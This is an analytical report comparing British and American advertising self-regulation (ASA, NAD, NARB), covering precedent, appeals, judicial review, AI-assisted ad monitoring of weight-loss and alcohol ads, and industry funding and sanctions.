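Virgin relied on the 68% who had understood the fuel correctly. The ASA relied on the remaining respondents and on a true-or-false question in which roughly 30% accepted that SAF had "zero impact on the environment". So, depending on the question, either one in nine respondents or nearly one in three showed the misreading that most worried the ASA. The 30% figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

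The survey supports the ASA's prediction that a noticeable minority would misunderstand, but it is much weaker evidence that the ad caused the misunderstanding. The ASA's ruling mentions no comparison group that answered the same questions without hearing the ad, and some people may already have believed that SAF was harmless. Also, the 21% who thought SAF was no better than jet fuel, or worse, had made the opposite mistake, so the ad had not led them to overestimate the fuel's benefits.

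The fibre research is a different kind of comparison, because the ASA asked the public for its understanding and then adopted it. The match therefore doesn't show how well the Council guesses the public's understanding unaided.

Both pieces of research concern misleading ads. Research on taste and harm would test something different. If a panel and the public agree that an ad is too violent for children, that shows they share a standard of what is acceptable, but not that the panel can predict what the public will take "offset" or "100% sustainable" to mean.

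### How closely a panel should follow its own decisions

The best reason for flexibility is that words and audiences change. Few homes could get full fibre when the ASA began looking at "fibre" ads. As full fibre spreads, customers may come to expect it when they see the word. A panel bound by its 2017 reading would then be relying on an understanding that customers no longer had. Facts change too, and the ASA said only that there were *currently* no technologies that could support Etihad's claim, which leaves room for a future airline with better evidence.

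Binding precedent would also give a lot of power to whoever brought the first case. At NAD, a large company can choose a badly drafted ad from a weak opponent, win quickly on the Fast-Track and create a decision that affects its stronger competitors. Those competitors can still argue later that the decision was wrong. If the decision bound NAD, they would have to accept the result of a case they had no chance to defend.

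The case for stricter precedent rests on fairness to advertisers, who have to spend money before they know how a panel will read the ad. Virgin lost even though it used the government's wording and its ad passed Radiocentre's checks. It is also unfair if two companies make the same claim to the same audience and only one loses, because the loser bears a cost that its competitor avoids. Uncertainty hurts small companies most, since they are the least able to pay a lawyer to compare ten rulings.

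The panel can avoid much of this conflict by separating its test from its findings. The test, such as how many people must misunderstand an ad, should stay the same from case to case unless the panel announces a change. Its findings about what people understand and what technology can do should change with the evidence. By this standard, the ASA was right to treat "more sustainably" differently from "sustainable", but it should have said whether 11% counted as a "significant proportion".

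The ASA could achieve most of this with a small change to its rulings. Each ruling could name the closest earlier decision, even if that decision favoured the advertiser, and explain in a sentence or two why the ASA did or didn't follow it. Staff already look for similar cases, so this would add little work. In the Qatar ruling, it would have meant adding a sentence about the Barclays decision.

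## Appeals, independent review and the courts

Anyone who loses a case at the ASA or NAD may be able to ask someone else to review the decision. The ASA's Independent Reviewer checks whether the Council made a serious mistake. NARB, the American appeal body, decides the disputed points afresh. A few British disputes have then gone to the High Court.

### The ASA's Independent Reviewer

Asbof, which collects the levy that funds the ASA, appoints one person as Independent Reviewer. Under the ASA's procedures, either side can ask for a review within 21 days of the date on the letter announcing the Council's decision. The procedures set no fee, and there are no hearings. A company's chair, chief executive or equivalent should sign its request, and the Reviewer won't accept one made only by its solicitor.

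A request needs at least one of three grounds:

1. Relevant evidence has become available that nobody could reasonably have supplied during the investigation.
2. The Council's decision has a substantial flaw.
3. The process that led to the decision had a substantial flaw.

The first ground is narrow because evidence produced after the case doesn't count. If Dorran lost its heater case and then tested the heater in a large living room, the Reviewer would ignore the result. Dorran would have a better chance if staff had left its bedroom test out of the Council's papers, because that omission could be a substantial flaw in the process.

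A flaw in the decision itself has to be serious. Sir Hayden Phillips, who was Reviewer for 15 years until 2025, said in the ASA's *2024 Independent Reviewer's report* that he asked whether a ruling was "irrational or indefensible", as a court would in judicial review. In one of his cases that year, a company that makes diamonds from atmospheric carbon had advertised "the world's rarest diamonds". The Council thought people would associate rarity with a finite natural resource, and Phillips agreed that this was common sense.

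Before deciding on a request to review a formal ruling, the Reviewer asks the ASA's chief executive to respond to it. The Reviewer can then reject the request, correct minor factual errors, send the case back to the Council with a recommendation, or have staff reopen the investigation under the Reviewer's supervision. The Council must consider a recommendation but can reject it, and its decision is final, so the body that made the ruling also decides whether it was wrong. The original ruling normally stands during the review.

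In May 2026 the ASA gave the Reviewer the power to decline a review even if the request meets one of the three grounds. The Reviewer can use it if correcting the flaw would be highly unlikely to make a substantial difference to the outcome for the person who asked. This will save time, but a case about a food supplement shows a possible drawback.

Zoe, a nutrition company, advertised its supplement with the words "No ultra-processed pills, no shakes, just real food". A professor of nutrition complained that this implied the product had no ultra-processed ingredients. The Council upheld the complaint, reasoning that the average consumer would find the claim misleading if they understood how heavily one ingredient, chicory inulin, was processed. But few shoppers know how chicory inulin is made, and the ASA is supposed to judge an ad by what its audience knows.

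Rachel Childs, the interim Reviewer who followed Phillips, describes the case in the ASA's *2025 Independent Reviewer's report*. She found a substantial flaw in how the Council had described the average consumer, and the ruling hadn't properly explained how the ad would materially mislead anyone. After a new investigation, the Council upheld the complaint again, this time explaining what a significant minority of consumers would expect from the ad. Because the outcome for Zoe didn't change, a Reviewer with the new power might have declined the case. The faulty reasoning would then have stayed on the ASA's website, where other advertisers could have relied on it.

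### How often reviews change anything

The two Reviewers' reports give these figures for broadcast and non-broadcast cases together.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 33 | 18 | 16 |
| Ineligible or withdrawn | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Considered but not referred to the Council | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Referred to the Council | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Decisions reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Reviewer referred three cases in 2025. One led to a change of wording, and two were still in progress when Childs reported.

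The row of zeros is not conclusive, because six of the seven referrals in 2023 appear as reopened investigations, which can end in a different ruling. The two reports also disagree about 2024. Phillips counted one unchanged decision, one change of wording and one reopened investigation, while Childs's table lists all three as reopened investigations.

The ASA sometimes reverses its own rulings. In June 2025 it upheld two complaints that "Ladbucks", a rewards scheme run by the bookmaker Ladbrokes, resembled the in-game currencies of Fortnite and Roblox. *UK ad watchdog reverses ruling against Ladbrokes Ladbucks campaign*, in Focus Gaming News, reports that the ASA later withdrew that finding, accepting that adult loyalty schemes commonly use tokens. The 2025 figures include no reversal, so the Ladbrokes case may have been one of the two still in progress.

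### Appeals to NARB

An advertiser that loses at NAD has a right to appeal to NARB, but a challenger needs permission from the NARB chair. The challenger has ten business days to send the chair a letter explaining why there is a "substantial likelihood" that NARB would reach a different result, along with a non-refundable $5,000 fee. The advertiser and NAD can each reply before the chair decides. If one side's appeal goes ahead, the other can usually add issues of its own.

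BBB National Programs' July 2025 procedures set the appeal fee at $33,750 for Standard and Fast-Track cases and $38,500 for Complex ones. National Partners pay 20% less, and a challenger's $5,000 counts towards the total. Unlike NAD's filing fees, appeal fees don't depend on a company's revenue. In a Fast-Track case, a small advertiser might have to pay more than twice as much to appeal as a small challenger paid to file, unless it can show hardship.

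The panel for a Standard or Complex case normally has three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public, and needs three votes to decide. The three advertisers could therefore decide a case by themselves, whereas lay members have the majority on the ASA Council. A member can't sit if their employer sells a directly competing product, or if their agency represents a client that does. Either party can also object to a particular member for cause.

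Both sides can attend the hearing, make new arguments and answer the panel's questions, but the panel decides the case afresh, using only the evidence that NAD had. If the advertiser has kept some of its evidence confidential, the challenger must leave the room while the panel discusses that evidence, even if the challenger brought the appeal.

Fast-Track appeals are more one-sided because only the advertiser can appeal. A challenger that chooses the Fast-Track therefore gives up any chance of correcting a mistaken decision against it. The appeal panel can have as few as three members, and two votes are enough to decide.

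A challenger who gets permission to appeal may still lose. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) describes a case in which NAD allowed the infant-formula company Kendal Nutricare to link an ingredient of whole milk with cognitive development, and Nurture, a competitor, appealed. The NARB chair must have seen a substantial likelihood of a different result, but the panel agreed with NAD. It thought that people who buy organic infant formula are relatively sophisticated and would not misunderstand the claims.

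The BBB National Programs annual report gives two conflicting sets of results for appeals against NAD decisions in 2025. The summary table shows eight appeals heard and NAD's decision upheld in all eight. The list of individual cases shows six decisions upheld, one upheld in part and one, about T-Mobile's phone service, overturned. The list is probably more reliable because it names each case. "Upheld" here means that NAD's decision stood, while at the ASA it means that the complaint succeeded.

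NARB heard five appeals in 2024 and upheld three decisions, upheld one in part and overturned one, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). Parties appealed 8% of cases that year, down from 13% in 2023. The seven appeals filed in 2025 would be about 5% of the cases NAD closed.

### Looking for serious flaws or deciding again

A panel that decides a case afresh can correct any error, not just an indefensible one. This seems the better way to find mistakes, although the panel can also make its own.

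If 100 difficult cases go to appeal, the first decision might be right in 80 of them. An appeal panel that is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first body's, would correct 16 of the 20 wrong decisions. It would also overturn 16 of the 80 correct ones. The panel would therefore reverse 32 decisions and leave 20 wrong results, as many as before.

Suppose 20 of 100 decisions under appeal are wrong. An appeal panel that decided each case afresh and was right 90% of the time would correct 18 mistakes and introduce eight, leaving ten wrong results. A cautious reviewer who stepped in only when the mistake was obvious might correct five and introduce none, leaving 15. On these numbers, deciding afresh leaves fewer mistakes than the cautious reviewer only if the panel is right more than 85% of the time.

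NARB panels have some advantages over NAD's attorneys. They can concentrate on the points the parties still dispute, they can read NAD's reasons, and their members bring experience that NAD's attorneys may lack. But they see the same evidence, so if an important study never reached NAD, a panel can't consider it either. NARB's results don't show whether its panels are more accurate than NAD, because nobody has an independent answer to compare their decisions with.

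The ASA has good reason to limit its Reviewer, because one person's view of what a photograph implies is unlikely to be better than that of the Council's 12 members. Childs made a similar point when she declined to reopen a complaint about the offence caused by a *Telegraph* poster on transgender athletes, saying her job was not to replace the Council's judgment with her own.

Because of this restraint, no one corrects the Council's ordinary misreadings. The Council might decide that passers-by would take Dorran's photograph as a promise of large rooms, when most of them see only a happy family. That decision would be mistaken but rational, so the Reviewer would have to let it stand.

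A panel ruling on AI persuasion would probably make many mistakes of this kind, since sensible people can disagree about whether a conversation put unfair pressure on someone. Checking only for irrational decisions would miss most of them. Having a second panel judge the same conversations without seeing the first panel's answers would at least show how often the two disagreed.

### Why reversal rates don't measure mistakes

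NARB changed at least part of four of the 13 decisions it reviewed in 2024 and 2025, with the 2025 cases counted from the case list. The ASA recorded no reversals after 67 requests for review in three years. NARB decides cases afresh, while the Reviewer looks only for serious flaws, so the difference doesn't show that the ASA is more accurate than NAD.

Neither figure is much evidence about decisions that nobody appealed. Taylor Wessing's *A visual guide to ASA rulings* (2025) counts 85 rulings in the three months to mid-August 2025, with 82% upheld. About 70 of those rulings therefore went against an advertiser, yet the Reviewer received only 16 requests in the whole year from advertisers and complainants combined.

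Losing parties have many reasons not to appeal that are unrelated to whether the decision was right. The campaign may already be over, or changing a headline may be cheaper than paying a lawyer. An advertiser may not want to draw more attention to a ruling that it misled people. A member of the public who complained about a heater ad has even less to gain from asking for a review.

The cases that go to appeal could be unusually weak or unusually strong. If companies appeal mainly when they have spotted an obvious mistake, the reversal rate will exaggerate the error rate across all decisions. If they appeal mainly to save a major campaign, however weak their case, the bias could go either way.

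Most of the ASA's decisions are not eligible for review, because the Reviewer can consider only decisions of the Council. If 1% of the cases closed in 2025 had been decided wrongly, there would have been 222 mistakes, almost 14 times the number of review requests that year. A mistake could appear in the reversal figures only if staff had first sent the case to the Council.

NARB's figures have a similar gap. Challengers find it harder to appeal than advertisers do, so wrongly lenient decisions are less likely to reach a panel than wrongly harsh ones.

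### How far English courts will go

A company can challenge the ASA in the High Court by judicial review, as CityFibre did over the word "fibre". Sainsbury's had tried a different route five years earlier, and its case shows which questions judges will decide and which they will leave to the regulator.

Tesco's "Price Promise" compared its prices with its competitors'. Sainsbury's complained to the ASA that Tesco wasn't comparing like with like, because it ignored differences in quality, provenance and ethics that mattered to many shoppers. The ASA found that Tesco could compare the products because they met the same needs or served the same purpose (Brick Court Chambers, *Administrative Court rejects challenge to supermarket price comparison advertising*, 2014). Sainsbury's asked Phillips, the Independent Reviewer at the time, to review the decision, and Phillips left it unchanged.

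Sainsbury's then took the Reviewer to court. In March 2014 the High Court allowed the claim to proceed because there was arguably an error of law, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2014). That November, Mr Justice Wilkie rejected all four of Sainsbury's points and dismissed the claim in *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd, R (on the application of) v The Independent Reviewer* (2014).

Wilkie held that the court had to decide for itself whether the law allowed the "determining factor" test, which Tesco had used to judge whether products were interchangeable enough to compare. No rule prevented Tesco from comparing products with different ethical credentials or origins, so whether a particular difference made a comparison unfair was a question of fact and degree. On that question, the court would let Phillips's answer stand unless it was unreasonable.

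A decision is "Wednesbury unreasonable" only if it is so unreasonable that no sensible body could have made it. Counsel's *R (the application of Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd) v Independent Reviewer of Advertising*, a summary in a magazine for barristers, reports that Phillips was neither wrong in law nor unreasonable in this sense. Wilkie was asking whether Phillips could lawfully find no substantial flaw in the ASA's decision, which is a much easier test for a regulator to pass than whether the ASA was right about Tesco's customers.

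A court can therefore correct the ASA for using the wrong legal test, but it is unlikely to help an advertiser that only disagrees about how shoppers would read an ad. Sainsbury's and CityFibre could both afford to go to court, but most companies that receive an ASA ruling, and most complainants, could not.

### NAD decisions and American courts

An American judge doesn't have to follow an NAD or NARB decision, since both are part of a private system and neither rules on whether anyone has broken the law. A judge might find NAD's reasoning useful, but has to apply the law to the evidence in court. An advertiser can therefore still be sued after winning at NAD, and a loss there doesn't prove that it broke the law.

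A company that disagrees with NARB also has less need to go to court than CityFibre did, because it can refuse to follow the recommendation. If it refuses, however, NARB will refer the case to a government agency.

Under the procedures, companies that take part agree not to subpoena documents or witnesses from NAD or NARB about the case, and must pay the legal costs if they try. The only exception is a subpoena to authenticate a published decision. A later court may therefore be able to read NAD's conclusions and reasons but is unlikely to see its file, and the parties have to prove their case again with their own evidence.

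## Applying rulings in bulk with automated monitoring

The ASA published 298 formal rulings in 2025, but ASA & CAP report that advertisers amended or removed 22,383 ads that year because of the regulator's work. Since a ruling settles only the complaint about one ad, the ASA needs another way to reach everyone else who uses the same tactic. It does this by treating some rulings as test cases:

1. The Council rules on a few ads that use a common tactic.
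2. CAP turns the rulings into guidance or an **Enforcement Notice**, which the ASA's *Updated Enforcement Notice issued on weight-loss prescription medicine ads* describes as a formal warning to businesses.
3. Staff search for similar ads.
4. They tell the advertisers to change or remove those ads.
5. They search again later to see whether the trade has complied.

The total of 22,383 is a poor guide to how many misleading ads the ASA stopped. According to the ASA's performance figures, all but 399 of those ads were for prescription-only medicines, so about 98% of the total came from enforcing one rule. The 399 can't include every other ad that changed after a complaint, because the ASA closed more than 2,700 informal cases with action taken in the same year. The total probably counts mainly the compliance team's work.

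### The weight-loss injections

British law bans companies from advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, and rule 12.12 of the CAP Code repeats the ban. It applies whether or not an ad misleads anyone, so even an accurate ad for the weight-loss injection Wegovy would break it. But many of the ads never named a drug, so the ASA had to decide what consumers would take from them, which is much like identifying an implied claim.

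Ads for these medicines increased sharply in late 2024, and the ASA warned advertisers that December. In January 2025 it found about 1,800 paid ads that might be promoting a prescription medicine, and around a quarter of them named a medication. CAP contacted 20 advertisers that were naming the drugs, and the ASA reported that a quarter of them were still doing so by early March.

In April 2025, CAP and the regulators for medicines and pharmacies jointly issued an Enforcement Notice to all 13,214 pharmacies on the pharmacy regulator's register. They reminded companies that the law already prohibited naming the drugs in ads. The ASA was still investigating 12 cases about other common advertising approaches and said it would update the notice after ruling on them.

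The ASA published nine rulings that July. In *Hexpress Healthcare Ltd*, the ad showed part of an injection pen with the company's own logo on it and offered a "once-a-week" treatment "from £139.50 per pen" with a 10% discount code. Hexpress said the ad promoted its doctors' consultations and that the discount applied to those.

The ASA thought consumers would recognise the pen, even though the ad showed only part of it. It thought they would also take "once-a-week" to mean an injection such as Wegovy, because the main non-prescription alternative was a tablet taken three times a day. The ad linked to a page with pictures of Wegovy boxes at the top, next to the discount code. The ASA concluded that the ad promoted a prescription medicine, even though it didn't name one.

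Other test cases were simpler. The ASA's *Phlo Technologies Ltd* concerned a Google search ad with the words "Weight loss Injections". The ad in the ASA's *Express Healthcare Ltd* included the words "Obesity Treatment Jab" and showed a package with a picture of a vial on it.

In September, CAP's *Enforcement Notice* (2025) turned the rulings into instructions. Advertisers had to remove:

- the names of prescription medicines
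- descriptions that consumers would probably take as references to them, such as "Weight Loss Pen" or "GLP-1"
- images that consumers would probably see as injection pens
- links to pages promoting the medicines

They could still promote a consultation.

The rulings mattered because few ads broke the rule in the most obvious way, by naming a drug. The ASA's *How we're trimming down problem ads for weight-loss prescription-only medicines* reports that staff had found only 80 such ads among 10,000 weight-loss ads from 35 pharmacies. Most of the problem ads relied on hints or pictures of injection pens, which a search for brand names would have missed. Until July, CAP had no recent rulings to show that these ads broke the rule.

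CAP (2026) reports that the ASA captured more than 95,000 paid ads from 44 advertisers between February 2025 and January 2026, including about 35,000 for weight-management services. Staff judged that around 900, from 38 advertisers, probably broke the rules. CAP contacted 46 advertisers, including some it had learned about through complaints. One didn't reply, and CAP referred it to the pharmacy regulator. The others all promised to change or remove their ads where CAP asked them to.

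The share of ads likely to break the rules fell from 7% at the start to 4% after the April notice and 1% after the September one. There was no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But the letters probably made some difference, because they went to nearly every large advertiser in the market and the rate stayed at 1% while the number of ads grew.

The 1% is probably too low, though. Staff reviewed the ads that the system had flagged, and CAP doesn't estimate how many breaches the system missed. If the system caught about two-thirds of all breaches, the true rate would be around 1.5%.

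Advertisers have also kept finding new approaches. The ASA's *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines* reports 18 rulings since the start of 2025. When new weight-loss tablets arrived, the regulators had to warn advertisers about phrases such as "oral GLP-1s", in the ASA's *Warning on promoting newly licensed prescription-only medicines and unlicensed medicines*. Rulings against SkinnyJab and two other clinics had led to an earlier notice, described in the ASA's *Prescription-only weight loss products*, and SkinnyJab appeared again in the December 2025 rulings covered by Osborne Clarke's *ASA bans weight loss medication ads for breaching prescription medicine rules*.

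### How the monitoring system works

The searches depend on the Active Ad Monitoring system, which the ASA built itself. It works in six steps:

1. **Capture.** The system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites. It uses public sources, the ASA's own monitoring tools and private datasets.
2. **Screening.** AI models look for ads relevant to a particular issue, such as weight-loss treatment.
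3. **Flagging.** The models pick out ads that may break the rules.
4. **Expert review.** Each week, staff get an organised list of ads with an explanation of the possible problem in each. They can also search the collection themselves.
5. **Action.** Staff contact the advertiser, ask a platform to take the ad down, or open an investigation.
6. **Feedback.** The ASA uses what it has learned to adjust the system.

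The system processed 28 million ads in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023, according to an ASA briefing. In 2025 it processed nearly 60 million and contributed to 36 projects. The ASA can screen only the ads it can collect. By mid-2025 it had direct data connections to Meta's and Google's public ad archives, and both companies later made multi-year commitments to improve its access.

Dividing 22,383 by 60 million would not give a breach rate, because the system checked most of those ads only for relevance to a topic, and advertisers changed many ads that it had never captured. The ASA reported that 84% of the ads that advertisers amended or withdrew in the first half of 2025 were unpaid content, whereas much of the large-scale monitoring covers paid ads. More scanning doesn't necessarily lead to more changes. Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads* gives 33,903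 changed ads for 2024, so the total fell by a third while the number of ads scanned doubled.

The ASA has used the same method on misleading claims. After its 2023 rulings on airlines, it searched about 140,000 air travel ads for similar wording and found five clear breaches, all from one advertiser. The ASA's *Clearing the air* presents the result as good news, and it does suggest that airlines read the rulings. But the search could have missed an airline that replaced "sustainable" with a new misleading phrase.

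By contrast, the ASA's *Snapshot report environmental claims in travel agent ads*, which covered a broader search, found only 319 ads with environmental claims among 362,000, but 67% of the 319 probably broke the rules. The ASA's summary of the same work, *Environmental claims by travel agents*, gives slightly different figures and counts 213 likely breaches from 23 advertisers. Almost all the ads were irrelevant, so the system saved staff a great deal of reading, though people still had to judge the claims.

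### From complaints to proactive work

In 2012, the ASA spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025, it spent 45% on proactive work and 38% on complaints. The share for "preventative/proactive" work in the ASA's performance figures is higher, at 61%, probably because it also includes advice and training.

This changes which ads come before the Council. Data science identified 68 of the 298 cases with formal rulings in 2025, or 23%. Nobody had to complain about those ads, but staff had to decide what to look for. A system set up to find injection pens won't discover that a broadband company has started hiding a charge, but a customer might. The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, has said complaints work "remains vital" and that the regulator must not cut it too far or too fast.

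### The alcohol study

The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) on alcohol advertising is its most ambitious published test of AI screening. Earlier projects mostly used models to look for a specific problem, but this one used a large language model to judge ads against every rule in the Code's alcohol section.

The monitoring system collected nearly 6,000 paid online ads over one month in early 2025. The ads were for alcoholic drinks, alcohol-free versions, bars or events. The model received the text and images of each ad, and its instructions included the alcohol rules, examples from earlier rulings and principles that ASA experts use. It flagged ads that seemed likely to break a rule and gave reasons. Staff who specialised in alcohol advertising reviewed every flagged ad and a sample of the ads that the model had not flagged.

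The ASA reports two measures of the model's accuracy:

- **Precision**, the share of flagged ads that had a possible problem when an expert looked, was about 40%.
- **Recall**, the share of all the problem ads that the model flagged, was about 65%.

The model flagged 65 of every 100 ads with a possible problem and missed the other 35. Staff had to read about 163 flagged ads to find those 65, and the other 98 were fine.

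After human review and statistical adjustment, the ASA estimated that 96% of ads for alcoholic drinks very likely complied, 2% very likely didn't and 2% were borderline. Each figure is plus or minus one percentage point. In total, the ASA assessed 101 ads as likely breaches.

The most common problem was encouraging irresponsible drinking, mainly in ads for venues. One mock-up based on a real ad invited students to "Get Pounded on Smirnoff". Other ads made banned health claims, such as "Gentle on the Waistline", or used cartoons and sweets that would appeal to children. The borderline ads were subtler and might hint that drinking leads to confidence or attractiveness, or that an event would be less fun without alcohol.

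Possible problems were much more common in ads for alcohol-free drinks, at about 48%. In almost all of these cases, the ad left out the drink's alcohol content or didn't show it clearly. The Code requires ads to state the alcohol content prominently because a drink sold as an alcohol-free alternative can contain up to 0.5% alcohol, and some people need to avoid even that. CAP said it would contact advertisers responsible for clear breaches and publish guidance for companies selling these drinks.

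The 96% estimate covers only the ads that the system could capture, not a random sample of all alcohol advertising. Staff judged the ads without hearing from the advertisers. They also applied only the alcohol rules, so an ad with a misleading price could count as compliant.

Recall is the least certain figure. Suppose 240 of 6,000 ads were problem ads, and the model flagged 390 ads, including 156 of the 240. That would match the ASA's precision and recall. The other 84 problem ads would be among the 5,610 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who checked 200 of those would expect to find three. Finding only one would put the estimate of recall at about 85%, while finding six would put it at about 48%. The ASA doesn't say how many unflagged ads it checked.

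### Why most flags can be wrong

When breaches are rare, even an accurate system will produce many false alarms, because it checks so many compliant ads. So one model for alcohol ads may still be accurate even though it was right about only 40% of the ads it flagged.

A hypothetical system screens 1,000,000 items, of which 1% break the rules. It catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the clean items.

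| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Clean | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | **58,500** | **941,500** | **1,000,000** |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are real breaches, or about 15%. If the regulator sent warnings automatically, 49,500 of them would concern compliant ads. If staff spent two minutes checking each flag, they would need 1,950 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and 1,000 breaches would still go undetected.

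If the system found all 10,000 breaches, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

The share of correct flags also depends on how often advertisers break the rules. If 7% of the items broke the rules, as in the weight-loss market when monitoring began, 58% of the same system's flags would be correct. At 1%, where that market ended up, only 15% would be. Successful enforcement therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, and a regulator that judged its monitoring by the number of breaches found per hour of review would be tempted to stop even though the monitoring was working.

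Screening is still worthwhile on these numbers. A reviewer would find about 15 breaches in every 100 flagged items, compared with one in every 100 items picked at random. About one in 940 unflagged items is also a breach. Checking all of those by hand would be impractical, but a regulator can read a random sample to estimate how many breaches the system misses.

### What a model can screen, and what needs a person

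Ads for prescription medicines suit automated screening because the breach is usually visible in the ad or on the page it links to. If the ad says "Mounjaro", no evidence from the advertiser could make it acceptable. But whether an ad is misleading can depend on evidence that only the advertiser holds. In mid-2025, for example, the ASA was reviewing the impact of its work on mini-heaters. A model could probably pick out every heater ad that showed a large living room, but it could not tell which companies had tested their heaters in one. For claims that need proof, a model that sees only the ad can at most identify the ones worth asking about.

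Missing labels are the easiest thing to screen for. A system can check whether an ad states the alcohol content, although someone may still have to decide whether a small line of text is "prominent". Screening can also handle features that a model has to estimate, such as age, if the regulator leaves a margin for error. The Code restricts the use of people under 25 in gambling and alcohol ads. In work described by the ASA, age-prediction models flagged anyone likely to be under 30, and experts then looked for those who seemed to be under 25. The higher threshold produces more false alarms but should miss fewer people under 25.

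Implied claims are harder to judge in bulk. The word "eco" is easy to find, but someone still has to decide what it implies when it is part of a hotel's name. Loveholidays said that such names were the hotels' trading names and not environmental claims by the travel agent, but the ASA banned its ad, as Decision Marketing's *Major travel brands sent packing over 'eco' ad claims* reports.

The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* states flatly that AI systems "cannot make the careful judgements" that regulation needs. The alcohol study doesn't prove this. In one borderline example, the model flagged an ad with the line "The night of your life" and a picture of flying underwear because it found an implied link between alcohol and sexual success. The experts agreed that the ad raised concerns, but said they would need to investigate before deciding whether it broke the rules.

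The trial also used a model from 2025, and the ASA said it was experimenting with newer ones. A fairer test would have several experts judge the same ads separately, then compare how often the model disagreed with them and how often they disagreed with one another. Even if the model disagreed no more often than the experts did, the ASA would have good reason to keep people in charge of borderline cases, because advertisers should be able to argue with whoever decides.

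### How a mistake in a test case spreads

If the Council misreads an ad in a test case, the mistake can affect a whole market, not just the one company that would wrongly lose an ad in an ordinary case.

Suppose the Council decided that a phrase referred to weight-loss injections, when most people took it to mean a diet plan. If CAP put the phrase in an Enforcement Notice, and 5% of the 35,000 weight-management ads used it, companies would have to change 1,750 lawful ads. The monitoring would show high compliance without revealing the mistake, because the ASA measures compliance against the notice.

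Few advertisers would dispute a ruling over one phrase. A pharmacy that wasn't part of the original case can't ask the Independent Reviewer to reconsider it, so to challenge the ruling it would have to keep using the phrase and wait for a case of its own.

A mistaken ruling could also affect the screening. In the alcohol study, the model's instructions included examples from earlier rulings. If one of those rulings were mistaken, the model would flag more ads like the one in that case, and staff who relied on the same ruling would agree with the flags. Precision would look high because it measures agreement with the ASA's experts.

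A wrongly lenient ruling spreads less visibly, because competitors can copy the cleared ad and staff have no reason to search for the claim again.

The weight-loss rulings were less risky than this example, because the law was clear and the medicines regulator advised on the wording in the Hexpress case. But not every test case was argued thoroughly. Express Healthcare never replied to the ASA, and its phrase "Obesity Treatment Jab" is now on the list CAP gives to everyone else.

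The ASA also ruled on how consumers would understand the ads before asking them. Its *How people interpret ads relating to prescription only weight loss medicines* explains that it commissioned research later. Pharmacy.biz reports that people who already knew about the medicines were more likely to see the ads as promotional. This suggests that the ASA's reading fits some consumers better than others. The rulings could still be right, since people who recognise an injection pen are probably also the most likely to ask for the drug. The research also found that 56% of people use terms such as "skinny jab", which aren't among the examples in the September notice, so a search limited to those examples would miss ads that use them.

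The best time to test a reading of an ad is before the notice goes out. The ASA could show the disputed ads to a few hundred people who know nothing about the case and ask what is for sale. If hardly anyone mentioned an injection, CAP could leave the disputed phrase or picture out of the notice and let the Council judge it case by case. A survey would be a small expense for a rule that 13,214 pharmacies have to follow.

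## Funding, sanctions and independence from the industry

The advertising industry pays for both the ASA and NAD, so each body depends on money from companies it may have to rule against. Neither can fine an advertiser. Critics of self-regulation usually start from one of these two facts.

### Who pays

British advertisers fund the ASA mainly through a voluntary levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, media agencies add the levy to their clients' invoices and pass the money each quarter to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof). A sister board, Basbof, collects the levy on television and radio ads. The ASA's *2025 Financial Report* also lists a 0.2% levy on some bulk mail contracts, and contributions from platforms, online search advertisers and teleshopping companies.

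Neither the ASA nor the two boards know which advertisers pay. If Dorran spent £50,000 on posters through an agency, its levy would be £50. The Council couldn't tell whether Dorran had paid, so Dorran would gain nothing by threatening to stop paying. This protects the ASA from any single advertiser, but not from an industry that lets the total fall short.

The levy already misses part of the market. The Advertising Association's *Remarks on the Future Funding of the BBC* forecast UK advertising spending of £46.0 billion for 2025, so a 0.1% levy on all of it would raise £46 million. But agencies collect most of the levy, and many small companies now buy ads directly from platforms. The association argues in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* that the funding model, largely unchanged since 1974, no longer fits this market.

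In 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to find a replacement. Decision Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul* reports that Google and Meta have provided interim funding to keep the system stable. In the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*, Google says it is committed to securing the regulator's long-term future.

The interim money solves one problem, but everyone knows that Google and Meta paid it, so anonymity doesn't protect the ASA from their influence as it does from Dorran's. The ASA also wants platforms to accept new responsibilities for the ads they carry. Nobody has shown that the money has influenced a decision, but a permanent model would be safer if platforms added the levy to every advertiser's bill, as agencies do, and passed it to Asbof without naming the advertisers.

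NAD can't hide who pays for a case, because the challenger pays the filing fee. In 2025 it closed 86 Standard, Fast-Track and Complex cases from outside challengers. At 2026 prices, fees for that many cases would total between $1.2 million and $4.7 million, before National Partner discounts and hardship waivers. The fee is the same whether the challenger wins or loses, but NAD still needs challengers to file again.

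A few companies bring cases often. In the case list that BBB National Programs published for 2025, AT&T brought ten of the 143 closed cases, including compliance checks, and was the advertiser in two. A company that also defends its own ads at NAD has some reason to want a fair process, even if it files more cases than it faces. A small company that appears there once, as a defendant, can't rely on that shared interest, and it might reasonably wonder whether NAD would be reluctant to rule against one of its best customers.

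### What happens to an advertiser that refuses

The two bodies have similar sanctions, which get more serious from top to bottom.

| Sanction | ASA and CAP | NAD and NARB |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish the ruling, and name advertisers that keep breaking the rules online | Publish a press release and the decision |
| Refusal of ad space | Ask publishers, poster companies and other media owners to refuse the ad | No formal power, though a television network may drop an ad |
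| Platform action | Ask search engines and social media companies to remove paid ads | Report the advertiser to platforms that have agreed to receive reports |
| Pre-vetting | Require persistent offenders to have their ads checked before publication | None |
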